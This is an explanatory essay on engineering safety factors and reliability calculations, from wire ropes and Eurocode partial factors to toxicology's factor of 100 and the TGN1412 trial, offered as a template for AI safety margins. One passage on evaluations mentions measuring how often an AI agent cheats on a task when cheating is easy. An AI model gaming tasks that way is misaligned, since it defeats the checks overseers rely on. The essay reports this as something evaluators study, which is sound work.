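# Safety factors and design margins as a template for AI safety margins

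## What a safety factor is and what it protects against

A safety factor is the ratio between the load a structure can bear and the load it is expected to bear in use. Engineers who design bridges, cranes, aircraft and foundations choose this ratio in advance, usually from a published code, so that the structure is stronger than its expected load requires. They do this because they cannot know the load or the strength exactly, or be sure their calculations are right. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to set similar margins, for instance by acting while a system's measured abilities are still some way below the level they judge dangerous.

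### Load, capacity and margin

Dr. Drang (2025), in *Factors of safety*, takes a steel wire rope one inch in diameter and hangs a weight of 20,000 pounds from it. A common rope of that size has a strength of 103,400 pounds. The weight is the load. The strength is the capacity, meaning the largest load the rope bears before it fails. The safety factor is one divided by the other:

safety factor = capacity ÷ load = 103,400 ÷ 20,000 = 5.17

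The safety factor has no units, so it is the same in pounds and kilograms. The margin is capacity minus load, which here is 83,400 pounds.

A rope under a steady pull can basically fail only by breaking, but most structures can fail in several ways, which engineers call failure modes. A horizontal beam with a weight on it can bend so far that it does not spring back. It can also move sideways and twist, a danger mainly for tall, thin beams. One slender part can buckle while the rest holds, or the bolts and welds at the ends can give way. Each mode has its own capacity and therefore its own safety factor. Suppose a beam could carry three times its load before it bent permanently, but only 1.1 times its load before it twisted over. It would be close to collapse even though its safety factor for bending was 3.

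Each margin in an aircraft applies to only one load condition, one location on a part and one failure mode, as Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure* explains. Building codes let designers skip the check for some failure modes when, for example, a flange is thick enough, but only because the code's writers have already ruled those modes out by calculation. Capacity can also be measured in time. Hansson (2006) notes in *Safe Design*, a philosopher's study of engineering practice, that engineers sometimes express a safety factor as the ratio of a part's estimated design life to its actual time in service.

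Some safety reserves are additive. Air traffic rules keep aeroplanes a minimum distance apart, and Hansson reserves the term "safety margin" for such fixed gaps. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) uses the advice to drive three seconds behind the car in front as its everyday example of a safety factor, although this is also a fixed gap. A factor of 5 requires 80,000 pounds of spare strength above a load of 20,000 pounds but only 8,000 above a load of 2,000, whereas an additive margin stays the same whatever the load. A factor also needs a scale with a true zero. Twice a weight has a definite meaning but twice a Celsius temperature does not, so a margin on the Celsius scale only makes sense as a number of degrees.

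### How engineers came to the numbers

Builders have added extra strength to structures since antiquity without putting a number on it. According to Hansson, the Oxford English Dictionary's earliest record of the term "safety factor" is from the engineer W. J. M. Rankine's *A Manual of Applied Mechanics* (1858). In the 1860s, the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension. For a long time after that, the numbers came mostly from experience. Dr. Drang writes that years without a collapse are a good argument for keeping a factor in use, but also make it tempting to see the factor as too cautious and reduce it.

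Present-day codes contain very different values:

- For large aeroplanes, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires a factor of 1.5 unless another rule specifies otherwise.
- For lifting equipment, the European Union's machinery regulation of 2023 sets a general value of 4 for chains, 5 for wire ropes and 7 for textile slings. It doubles these values for machines that lift people.
- For hoists that carry workers on building sites, the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Helicopters, Hoists, Elevators, and Conveyors* (2022) requires at least 7.60 for a rope moving at 50 feet per minute, rising in steps to 10.70 at 600 feet per minute.
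- For foundations, engineers usually work with factors between 2 and 4. A typical value for deep foundations such as piles is 3 where nobody has run a load test and 2 where somebody has.

Some of the reasons for the spread are clear from the rules. The European factor doubles when the rope carries people because a failure would do more harm than if it carried goods. The factor is lower for tested piles because a load test removes some of the doubt about the soil. Similarly, the factor of 7 for textile slings applies only if the manufacturer can show that the material is very good and the method of manufacture suits the use. Otherwise, the factor is higher. The hoist table includes no explanation for its rising values, but a faster hoist presumably jerks its ropes harder when it stops.

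The aviation rule gives no reason for its low figure. Weight is probably one reason, because an aeroplane carries its spare strength on every flight. Another may be that a neighbouring provision requires flight measurements to confirm the methods used to determine load intensities, unless those methods are already known to be reliable. The aviation and crane-rope factors also multiply different loads, so the figures 1.5 and 5 alone do not show which structure is safer, or by how much. Aviation codes apply their factors to the "limit load", which eCFR's *Loads*, from the corresponding US rules for helicopters, defines as the maximum load to be expected in service. The European coefficient for a crane rope applies to the working load marked on the component, so a sudden jerk on the hook uses up some of the factor.

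Spare capacity always has drawbacks, in nature as well as in engineering. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* gives the example of trees with thick stems, which survive storms better but can lose the competition for light to taller, more slender neighbours. A safety factor sets a balance between the danger of too little reserve and the drawbacks of reserve that is never used.

### Five sources of failure

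Factors of 5 or 10 look strange beside the precision of modern calculation. *The Structural Engineer*, a professional journal, carried an article on the subject, *A history of the safety factors* (2011), which points out that engineers compute loads and stresses to 0.01% and then add 50 to 100% on top. The practice makes more sense once it is clear how much the addition has to cover. Hansson takes from standard accounts of structural mechanics a list of five sources of failure, to which the wire rope supplies illustrations:

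1. Higher loads than the designer foresaw. Somebody hangs 30,000 pounds on the rope instead of 20,000.
2. Worse material than the designer foresaw. Some of the wires are thinner or weaker than the manufacturer's table assumes.
3. Imperfect theory of the failure mechanism. The formula that turns the strength of single wires into the strength of a rope is slightly wrong.
4. Unknown failure mechanisms. The rope fails in a way that nobody has yet described.
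5. Human error. The designer reads the wrong line of the table.

Engineers can readily describe variation in loads and materials with probabilities. A laboratory can break a thousand ropes to measure how their strength varies, a surveyor can record the weights on a thousand office floors, and an engineer can use such data to estimate how often load will exceed strength. But test data on a material are often too few to decide between two standard distributions, the gamma and the lognormal. The two give similar probabilities for ordinary specimens but can give very different ones for the very weak specimens that cause failures. Hansson gives this as a major reason why engineers keep using safety factors for risks that they would, in theory, rather treat as probabilities.

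Imperfect theory, unknown mechanisms and human error are mistakes in the engineer's knowledge or in its application, and laboratory tests cannot sample them. Hansson argues that a calculation can hardly account for the possibility that it is wrong. An engineer could estimate the probability that the theory of rope strength is mistaken, but would have no test data to support that estimate. A generous safety factor offers some protection without requiring one. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that the two approaches complement each other. Probabilistic analysis helps set priorities and judge the effect of safety measures, while safety factors remain indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

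However, spare strength protects against an unknown mechanism only if it happens to be the right kind of strength. A suspension bridge can have ample capacity for traffic and still lack capacity for a load that its designers left out of the calculation. Dr. Drang's examples are the Tacoma Narrows bridge, whose designers did not understand one of the loads on it, and the Liberty ships, whose steel cracked in a brittle way that engineers did not yet understand. He regards both as failures of the whole profession rather than of particular engineers. A safety factor therefore works well when the theory is roughly right, but when the theory is missing, its value depends partly on luck.

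Toxicologists rely heavily on a safety factor even when theory is thin. In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed setting the acceptable daily intake of a food additive by taking a dose that had caused no harm in laboratory animals and dividing it by 100. Toxicologists now usually explain the 100 as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and people, multiplied by another 10 for differences among people. They can apply the rule without knowing how the substance acts in the body.

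Clausen and Cantwell point out that the rule assumes monotonicity, meaning that a smaller dose is never more likely to cause the harm than a larger one. If that assumption is false, moving further below the tested dose does not reliably make people safer. They also question the common view that better knowledge allows a smaller factor. A study of how people and rats differ might find that people are far more sensitive to the substance, in which case the factor of 10 between the species would have to increase.

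### Models, evaluations and mechanistic understanding

An AI model that writes software and answers questions is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters or weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Programmers write the procedure that combines these numbers with an input to produce an output, but an automatic process called training sets the numbers. In each step of training, the program produces an output for an example, a formula scores how far that output is from the desired one, and the process shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. A language model first trains mostly on text, learning to predict the next word or part of a word. Later training rewards answers that people or other programs rate highly. After a huge number of such steps, the model can translate a letter or repair a faulty program, although nobody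 wrote rules for doing either. Developers call a model an agent when they also let it run commands, search the web and work through many steps on its own.

An evaluation tests what comes out of this process. Testers give the model a set of tasks or situations, record what it does and count how often it succeeds or behaves in a certain way. Some evaluations measure capability, such as the share of 200 programming tasks that an agent completes. Others measure behaviour, such as how often the agent cheats on a task when cheating is easy. Both kinds produce a frequency that applies to the conditions the testers chose, such as the wording of the instructions, the tools available and the number of attempts. As with the load test on a pile, testers examine the whole thing and don't have to know what goes on inside it.

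Mechanistic understanding, meaning knowledge of the internal computations that produce a model's behaviour, would supply that account. A developer can inspect every number in a model, but the numbers have no labels, and a single piece of behaviour can depend on a great many of them at once. Suppose an evaluation shows that a model gets 998 out of 1,000 whole-number sums right. Someone with mechanistic understanding would know whether the model carries digits as a schoolchild does, recalls sums from its training, or makes a good approximation. Unlike someone who has only the score, they could use that knowledge to work out which sums will go wrong, including sums much longer than any in the test. Interpretability researchers have worked out procedures like this for parts of some models, but nobody has a complete account of a large one.

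A bridge designer relies on both measured strengths and a theory of beams. Engineers measure the strength of steel by pulling specimens apart until they break, so the designer can apply a safety factor to that figure without a theory of atoms. The theory of beams lists the ways a beam can fail and gives the load at which each failure begins. An AI evaluator could similarly measure a model and leave a generous margin without a theory of its internals, but has nothing comparable to beam theory for a neural network. This leaves open whether the evaluator needs such a theory or whether enough testing can take its place.

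## How engineers calculate a margin

Engineers who have measured how loads and strengths vary can calculate how often load will exceed strength. Writers of building codes use such calculations to choose safety factors, which other engineers then apply without repeating the work.

### From load and capacity to a failure probability

Engineers write R for the capacity (or resistance) of a beam and S for the load on it. The margin is then

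g = R − S

The beam holds while g is positive and fails when g is negative. The boundary, g = 0, is the limit state. Each failure mode has its own limit state and needs its own calculation.

The simplest version of the calculation rests on two assumptions. R and S each follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell-shaped curve. They are also independent, which means that a weak beam is no more likely than a strong one to meet a heavy load. The failure probability then takes four steps:

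1. The mean of g is the mean capacity minus the mean load.
2. The variance of g (the square of its standard deviation) is σR² + σS². The two variances add up, although g is a difference, because doubt about either quantity adds to the doubt about the gap between them.
3. The reliability index is the mean margin divided by its standard deviation: β = (mean R − mean S) / √(σR² + σS²).
4. Since g is also normal, the probability that it falls below zero is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

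Suppose a beam has a mean capacity of 150 kN and a mean load of 100 kN. Its safety factor is 1.5 and its mean margin is 50 kN. If the standard deviations are 15 kN for capacity and 20 kN for load, the standard deviation of the margin is √(225 + 400) = 25 kN. β is therefore 50/25 = 2, and the failure probability is about 2.3%, or one in 44. If better quality control and a steadier load halve both standard deviations, the standard deviation of the margin falls to 12.5 kN, β rises to 4, and the failure probability drops to about 0.003%, or one in 32,000. The safety factor is still 1.5, but the failure probability is about 700 times lower.

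The result also depends on the assumption that load and capacity are independent. A wet winter can load a roof with heavy snow while damp weakens its timber. If high load tends to coincide with low capacity, with a correlation of −0.5 between them, the standard deviation of the margin in the wide-scatter case grows from 25 to about 30, β falls to 1.6, and the failure probability rises from 2.3% to 5%.

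Many real loads are not normally distributed. The survey *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) describes how engineers handle them. They convert every variable to a standard normal one and take β as the shortest distance from the average state to the limit state. The design point is the point on the limit state nearest to the average state, and is roughly the combination of load and capacity at which failure is most likely. For the beam above, the design point is a load and a capacity of 132, with either set of standard deviations.

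β also depends on what the engineer knows. Vrouwenvelder gives the example of a steel structure that inspectors examine for fatigue cracks in its tenth year. Its β goes up straight after the inspection, because the measurement has removed some uncertainty, although nobody has touched the steel. Some years later it drops below the original forecast, because the crack was larger than the designers had hoped.

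### Characteristic values and partial factors

Most designers never calculate β and instead use a check from their design code that needs only multiplication and division. The check starts from characteristic values, which are deliberately pessimistic estimates. A material's characteristic strength, for example, is usually the strength that 95% of specimens exceed. The designer divides the characteristic strength by one partial factor, multiplies the characteristic load by another, and accepts the beam if the reduced strength is at least as large as the increased load. Each partial factor covers the uncertainty in one quantity, whereas the older "global" factor covered all the uncertainties together.

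Vrouwenvelder gives a method for deriving the factors from the design point. Suppose code writers want every beam to be as reliable as the one with narrow scatter, for which β is 4. The characteristic strength, which 95% of such beams exceed, is 150 − 1.64 × 7.5 = 137.7. The material factor is this value divided by the design point, 137.7 ÷ 132 = 1.04. For loads, the method usually takes the mean as the characteristic value, so the load factor is the design point divided by the mean, 132 ÷ 100 = 1.32. With these factors, the beam with narrow scatter just passes the check.

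The beam with wide scatter fails this check. Its characteristic strength is only 125.4, which the material factor reduces to 120, well short of the required 132. Both beams would have passed with a global factor of 1.5. For the wide-scatter beam to pass here, the designer would have to raise its mean capacity from 150 to about 162, which lifts β from 2 to 2.5 and cuts the failure probability to 0.6%. That is still about 200 times the risk the code writers intended, because the characteristic strength accounts for the extra scatter in the material, but the load factor of 1.32 was derived for a load that varied half as much as this one.

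European design follows this pattern with more factors. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) lists the values for the Eurocodes, the common European standards for structures. Timber strength has a standard deviation of about 20% of the mean, so its characteristic strength is only 71% of the mean, and a partial factor of 1.3 reduces this to 54%. Reinforcing steel varies by less than 5%, and the same two steps leave 81% of its mean strength. Before comparing strength with load, the designer also multiplies permanent loads, such as the building's own weight, by 1.35 and variable loads, such as snow or people, by 1.5.

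A partial factor can understate the real margin. Structural steel has a factor of 1.0 on its yield strength, the stress at which it starts to stretch permanently. That factor adds no margin, but the characteristic value is so low that only about one specimen in 10,000 falls below it, and Köhler and colleagues expect steel beams to resist about 15% more bending than the formula predicts. Teichgräber (2024) studies such reserves, called "hidden safety", in *On the edge of structural code development*. These reserves become a problem when engineers replace a crude model with an accurate one, because the crude model's conservative bias helped keep the structure safe.

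### Reliability targets and calibration

Code writers need a target β before they can choose factors, and the target must refer to a stated period because a building has more chances to fail in 50 years than in one. The main Eurocode, EN 1990, sets a β of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings, rising to 4.3 where a failure would have severe consequences and falling to 3.3 where they would be slight. The American standard ASCE 7-22 uses 3.0 for ordinary buildings and ductile failure. STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* (2022) equates this to 3 failures per 100,000 buildings a year, which is consistent only if the American β also refers to about 50 years.

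| Target | β over 50 years | Failure probability over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| EN 1990, slight consequences | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 |
| EN 1990, ordinary | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| EN 1990, severe consequences | 4.3 | 1 in 120,000 |
| ASCE 7-22, ordinary, ductile failure | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |

A β is only comparable with another β from the same models, and the American and European committees used different models of loads and materials. So although the American target, taken literally, permits about 19 times as many failures as the European one, it does not imply 19 times as many collapses.

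In theory, engineers set a reliability target by weighing costs. Köhler (2020), in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, adds up the costs of construction, expected failure and eventual replacement, and looks for the strength at which the total is lowest. At that point, a little more strength costs as much as the expected losses it prevents. A separate limit to protect lives depends on how many people a failure would probably kill and how much society is willing to pay to save one of them. Weighing costs also explains why *Target Reliability*, guidance from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), recommends lower targets for existing structures, which are usually expensive to strengthen.

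Actual targets follow the theory only loosely. Vrouwenvelder points out that the Eurocode value takes no account of what extra safety costs, and that the code gives no indication of whether economy or human safety decided it. He calls this an unsolved problem among code makers. Historical events have also influenced the values. According to Teichgräber, British engineers in the early 20th century used a factor of 2.0 for reinforcing steel. In 1939, with steel scarce, the British Standards Institution cut it to 1.6 for bending and 1.8 for direct tension. After the war, engineers judged the lower values reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both.

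To calibrate a code, engineers look for a small set of factors that brings many different structures close to the target. Köhler and colleagues tested the Eurocode factors on 810 design situations, covering steel, concrete, timber, masonry, aluminium and foundations under different mixtures of load. They designed each case by the code, calculated its β, and gave common types of structure more weight. The average was 3.74, close to the target of 3.8, but single cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, so the highest failure probability was more than 2,000 times the lowest. Two other load formulas that countries may adopt gave averages of about 3.5 with somewhat less scatter. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes*, which used its own models, found an average above the target, but also large scatter and a non-negligible share of designs below the target.

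Much of the scatter comes from applying one factor of 1.5 to every variable load. When Köhler and colleagues let the factor differ by load type, the best fit was 1.60 for people and furniture, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow, and the factor for permanent loads fell from 1.35 to 1.19. The standard deviation of β across the cases fell from 0.46 to 0.24.

American engineers found the same problem within a single type of load, snow. Until ASCE 7-22, they multiplied the snow load expected once in 50 years by 1.6, a factor based on average behaviour at eight sites. Minneapolis gets dependable snow, so its worst winters are not far above its ordinary ones. In Baltimore, snow usually melts between storms, but a run of unusually cold storms could pile up several times the normal load. The new maps are meant to give the same β everywhere. STRUCTURE magazine reports that Baltimore's design snow load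 on the ground rose from 40 to 60 pounds per square foot, while loads in cities like Minneapolis may fall.

### Ductile and brittle failure

β measures how likely a failure is to begin, and leaves out what happens afterwards. A ductile part, such as a mild steel bar, stretches a long way before it breaks and goes on carrying load while it does so. People can see the sag and leave, or prop up the floor. A brittle part, such as a glass pane or an overloaded weld, breaks at once and drops everything it was carrying.

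Whether a part is ductile or brittle also affects the parts around it. Suppose two bars share a load of 100 equally and each should be able to carry 60, but a defect limits one to 45. If the bars are ductile, the defective one stretches at 45 and keeps holding that much. The sound bar carries the other 55, and the structure stands. If the bars are brittle, the defective one snaps, and the sound bar then has to carry the full 100 and snaps too.

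Codes therefore require more margin against brittle failure. Taras (2021), an overview of European steel design, gives partial factors of 1.0 to 1.1 on the stress at which steel yields but 1.25 on the stress at which it breaks. ASCE 7 raises its target β for ordinary buildings from 3.0 to 3.5 if the failure would be sudden or would spread through the structure, and to 4.0 if both are true. The step from 3.0 to 3.5 cuts the permitted probability of failure to about a sixth.

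A large factor is not always a sign of brittleness. The Eurocode factor is 1.5 for concrete in compression and 1.15 for reinforcing steel. Concrete fails more suddenly than steel, but its strength also varies more. Even so, designers of reinforced concrete beams try to make the steel yield before the concrete crushes, so that the beam gives warning. Broccardo and Royset's *Beyond the Design Point* makes the general point that two systems with the same failure probability can fail by very different mechanisms and with very different severity, differences that a single β does not show.

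### The tails of a distribution

Failures happen in the tails of the distributions, where load is exceptionally high or capacity exceptionally low, and there are almost no data. The American snow target corresponds to about one failure in 30,000 years for a given building. According to STRUCTURE magazine, snow records cover well under 150 years everywhere and less than 50 years in many places. Engineers therefore have to fit a curve to ordinary winters and extend it to winters more extreme than any on record.

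As with test data on materials, several curves can fit the data from ordinary winters equally well. Hansson calls this problem "distribution arbitrariness". The table below shows its effect on the beam with a safety factor of 1.5, keeping the beam's mean capacity at 150 and its mean load at 100. It compares the normal distribution with the lognormal, a slightly lopsided curve with a longer upper tail. In each row, the two distributions have the same means and standard deviations, and a few dozen measurements would seldom be enough to distinguish them.

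| Standard deviations of capacity and load | Failure probability, both normal | Failure probability, both lognormal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 20 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 34 | 1.3 |
| 7.5 and 10 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 8,200 | 3.9 |
| 5 and 6.7 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 44 million | 23 |

The choice of curve matters far more for a structure that almost never fails than for one that fails often. Grigoriu, Veneziano and Cornell (1979) described this problem in *Probabilistic Modelling as Decision Making*. It is especially severe where engineers demand high reliability and have little information. More testing gives limited help, because each ordinary specimen mainly adds to knowledge of the middle of the curve.

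The JCSS tells engineers, in the *Reliability* chapter of its model code, to calculate with standard types of distribution and to depart from them only after testing the alternative on representative data. Two engineers who follow this convention will get comparable values of β for a bridge and a warehouse. But β is then a score under agreed rules, and the failure probability that goes with it does not predict how many structures will fall down. Ditlevsen (1997) showed in *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* that two probabilistic codes that are about equally easy to justify can imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude. He concluded that the profession urgently needed one standard code.

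### Observed collapses and gross error

Proske and Schmid (2022), in *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings*, tested the calculations by comparing failure probabilities from 21 publications with recorded collapses. Excluding earthquakes and floods, the median calculated probability was about 1 in 94,000 per building per year, about three times the observed worldwide rate of about 1 in 300,000. With earthquakes and floods included, the ratio could lie anywhere from just below 1 to well over 20.

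This is reassuring about the general level of safety but is little help in judging whether any particular calculation is right. The calculated values ran from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻¹ a year, so the studies disagreed enormously even though the medians agree. The two figures also measure different events. A calculated failure usually means that one part has passed one limit state, which may not bring the building down, whereas the records count buildings that collapsed. The records also don't show how close the surviving buildings came to collapse. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* notes that engineers generally do not know how much reserve strength structures really have, because most structures never collapse.

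The records also include collapses caused by gross errors, which the calculations leave out. A gross error is a mistake such as a missing support, a misread drawing or the wrong grade of steel, and the model no longer describes a structure that contains one. Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, reviewed 216 publications and report that many studies blame human error for 60 to 90% of structural failures. They criticize how such figures are reached, because investigators in the building industry mostly stop once they have found somebody's error, without asking what deadlines, budgets or missing checks led to it. The share may therefore depend as much on where investigators stop looking as on what causes failures.

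Even the lower end of that range limits what better factors can achieve. If errors cause 60% of failures, halving the risk from ordinary variation prevents only 20% of failures, and if they cause 90%, it prevents 5%. Thorburn and MacArthur, two engineers writing as the European codes were being introduced, argued that too much attention to partial factors disguises the real risk, which is gross error in design or construction. Spare strength does absorb some errors. A factor of 1.5 will probably cover a load that the designer underestimated by 20%, but it won't make up for a missing column. Ren and colleagues point out that a partial factor doesn't affect how often people make mistakes or how large the mistakes are.

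Köhler replies that engineers can leave gross errors out of the calculation and still choose the right strength, because the cheapest design depends on how much each extra unit of strength reduces the probability of failure. If a beam with a missing support would collapse at any plausible strength, such errors raise the total risk but do not change the best size for the beam. The argument is sound for a missing support but weaker for the 20% mistake, where extra strength does reduce the probability of failure.

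Engineers deal with gross error mainly by other means, such as independent checking of drawings and site inspection. They also design for robustness, so that a local failure does not spread, whatever its cause. Vrouwenvelder observes that quality assurance and reliability analysis are still separate practices.

### Should probabilities replace safety factors?

The main argument for replacing the safety factor comes from the worked example. A factor of 1.5 can go with a risk of 1 in 44 or 1 in 32,000, so it is a poor measure of safety. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that because load and capacity both vary, their quotient has a distribution of values, and no single value has much engineering significance. It calls the probability of failure, a definite property of that distribution, the "only rational quantitative measure" of safety. The other argument is economic, because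 uneven reliability means that some structures contain material they do not need, which Köhler and colleagues see as a major obstacle to sustainable building.

Hansson answers with a thought experiment in which a shipbuilder has a convincing design for an unsinkable ship, and a risk analysis puts the chance of its sinking extremely low. Lifeboats would cost more than $1,000 million for each life they could be expected to save, and the same money would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. He accepts probabilistic analysis as a tool but worries that engineers who rely on it will concentrate on the dangers that have been quantified.

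Vrouwenvelder holds that, in principle, doubt about a probabilistic calculation is one more uncertainty to include in it. He treats probabilities as Bayesian degrees of belief and adds variables for errors in the model. Such a variable can cover a formula that is wrong by 10 or 20%, but nobody can choose a sensible value for a mechanism that is missing from the model. Vrouwenvelder accepts that engineers still rely on robustness and quality assurance for hazards they have forgotten or underestimated.

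Current codes largely support Doorn and Hansson's view that safety factors and probabilistic methods complement each other. Code writers use probability to determine that snow loads need a larger factor than furniture loads, a comparison that holds up fairly well even if the absolute values of β are doubtful. Designers still apply the factor in their checks, where it also gives some protection against errors outside the model. Codes also let designers choose between methods. Eurocode 7, the standard for foundations and other ground works, accepts reliability calculations alongside partial factors, prescriptive rules, testing and observation during construction, according to the European Commission Joint Research Centre's guidance, *Reliability-based verification of limit states for geotechnical structures*.

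The combination creates a risk of its own, because code writers who trim a factor until β matches its target remove any strength that the model doesn't require. A permanent-load factor of 1.19 may be enough for the variation in the model, but the old 1.35 may also have covered mistakes that the model omits, such as a floor finish heavier than the one on the drawings. Whether trimming makes buildings less safe depends on how many real errors are small enough for spare strength to cover.

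Clausen and Cantwell approach the dispute from decision theory, which usually holds that the right choice is the one with the best expected outcome, with each possible result weighted by its probability. They distinguish this criterion of rightness from a decision method, a procedure that people can actually follow, and they regard safety factor rules as decision methods. On their reading, objecting that a factor does not measure risk is like objecting that a driver who keeps three seconds behind the next car has not calculated the chance of a crash. A safety factor rule is meant to set a level of safety that is good enough, and the designer can then look for the cheapest beam that meets it.

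A decision method can still be bad, and Clausen and Cantwell say that engineers normally cannot tell exactly how much accuracy they lose by using a simple rule. Calibration lets them see part of this loss. In the Eurocode study, using one factor for all variable loads instead of three roughly doubled the scatter in β. For dangers that have no meaningful probability, code writers have nothing to calibrate against. Clausen and Cantwell call the factor in such cases an educated guess by people who cannot put off the decision, and they treat any claim that the result is safe enough as provisional.

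## How much engineers must understand before a margin can be trusted

Structural engineers base their safety factors on beam theory, long records of loads and many thousands of broken specimens. Toxicologists, American weapons laboratories and the managers of the Space Shuttle have all set margins with less knowledge, and these groups worked largely separately. *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson, 2006) found no sign that engineers and toxicologists had ever exchanged ideas about safety factors, although they face similar problems. When margins failed in these fields, the size of the factor was seldom the main reason.

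### A factor of 100 in toxicology

To find out how much of a substance people can safely swallow, toxicologists give groups of animals different daily doses and look for harm. The highest dose at which none appears is the no observed adverse effect level, or NOAEL. Suppose rats stay healthy on 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and fall ill at the next dose up. Dividing by the usual factor of 100 gives 0.04 mg/kg, or 2.8 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram person. If the study lasted only 90 days instead of about two years, toxicologists divide again, normally by less than 10 according to Clausen and Cantwell. Dividing by 3 would leave about 0.9 milligrams a day.

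*Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (2013), a review, describes how an expert committee of two United Nations agencies endorsed a safety factor of 100 in 1957. The committee called it arbitrary, but adequate "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". It meant the factor to cover differences between species, illness in the population, poor estimates of how much people eat, and additives that make each other more harmful. By the early 1980s toxicologists had assigned the whole 100 to two factors of 10, one for differences between species and one for differences among people, which left no allowance for poor intake estimates or interactions between additives.

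The starting dose may also be too high, because a small study can easily miss harm. A dose that harms one rat in ten has a 35% chance of harming none in a group of ten. Small studies therefore tend to produce higher NOAELs and higher permitted doses, which is the reverse of the practice for piles, where an engineer without a load test has to use a larger factor. The review cites cases in which effects as large as 25% went unnoticed at the NOAEL. Many toxicologists now prefer a "benchmark dose", which they find by fitting a curve to the results and estimating the dose that produces a set response, often 10%. They start from the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval, so a smaller study, which gives a wider interval, leads to a lower starting dose.

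The factor of 10 between species also doesn't depend on how much the toxicologist knows. Clausen and Cantwell invent a case with the same NOAEL of 4 mg/kg. The highest harmless dose for rats is estimated statistically at between 2 and 7.3 mg/kg, and people may be anywhere from 0.22 to 13 times as sensitive as rats, so the highest harmless dose for people could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 33 mg/kg. The rule gives 0.4 mg/kg, which is above the bottom of that range, so it permits a dose that the data do not support at the chosen level of confidence. Poorer data would widen the range, but the rule would still give 0.4 mg/kg.

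Toxicologists cannot test the factor on people, so how well it protects them is hard to measure. They can compare species, study how quickly different people break down the same drug, and estimate the share of chemicals for which 100 is too small. Published estimates of that share run from under 5% to nearly 40%. The review's own figure, for safe levels derived from rats, is 15 to 20%. Much of the spread comes from the choice of distribution, which also affects estimates of very small failure probabilities in structures. Some groups are also at particular risk, which averages don't show. For example, some people have a slow form of a liver enzyme that breaks down many drugs, and protecting 99% of them could take a factor of 52 for this difference alone, while the rule allows 10 for all differences among people.

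*Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* (Nielsen, Heiger-Bernays and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger calculation, in which Chiu and others replaced the fixed factors with probability distributions for more than 600 chemicals. At most official reference doses, the risk of the relevant effect was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, at a confidence level of 95%. At some doses it was below 1 in 10,000, and the highest risk was 62%. Some of the effects are much milder than others, so a high risk does not always mean a dangerous dose. Still, a risk of 1 in 100 is a thousand times the 1 in 100,000 that some toxicologists have proposed as a standard.

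The US Environmental Protection Agency has not yet written the probabilistic approach into its rules. Its results are sometimes close to those from conventional factors. For HFPO-DA, an industrial fluorine compound, *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data* gives 0.001 mg/kg a day with conventional factors and 0.0005 with distributions.

The monotonicity assumption is that a smaller dose is never more harmful than a larger one. Vitamins are an everyday exception, because too little also causes illness. *Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses* (More, Benford and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Food Safety Authority, reviews the evidence for others, starting from a survey of 179 sets of animal data from studies that had reported signs of a non-monotonic response. Only 10 sets passed all six checks for chance, outliers and implausible shapes, and in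 most of the rest a single odd dose group had probably distorted the curve. Exceptions are presumably rarer among chemicals in general, though most studies test too few doses to reveal one. The opinion describes them as particularly relevant for substances that act through receptors, as hormones do. Some knowledge of mechanism therefore helps toxicologists decide when to distrust the assumption, though they can apply it without that knowledge.

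In 2006 a safety margin of 500 failed. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) describes the first human trial of an antibody that activates immune cells through a receptor called CD28. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg, so the investigators gave six volunteers 0.1 mg/kg. Within minutes all six began to react, and they ended up in intensive care with several organs failing. The developer had chosen monkeys because the antibody binds to their CD28 about as strongly as to the human version. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* offers an explanation. The human cells that respond most are a kind of memory cell, and in macaques these cells lose CD28 as they mature. If that is right, the monkeys could hardly have shown the reaction at any dose, so dividing their safe dose by 500, or by any other number, did not show how far the human dose was from a dangerous one.

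Attarwala also describes fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug whose early tests were too short. Animals had tolerated a hundred times the human dose, and a pilot study of two to four weeks in 43 patients had at first shown no liver damage. In the thirteenth week of the next trial, a patient's liver began to fail. The investigators stopped the trial, but seven more patients fell severely ill and five of them died. When researchers later gave the drug to woodchucks for longer, the animals fell ill from the twelfth week onward.

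### Thresholds and cliffs

Physicists at American weapons laboratories know a great deal about how nuclear weapons work, but they cannot test a whole one because the United States has stopped nuclear tests. The laboratories developed quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) to judge the weapons from old results, experiments on parts, simulations and expert judgement. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, reviewed the method for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, and explained it using the ignition of a petrol engine as an example.

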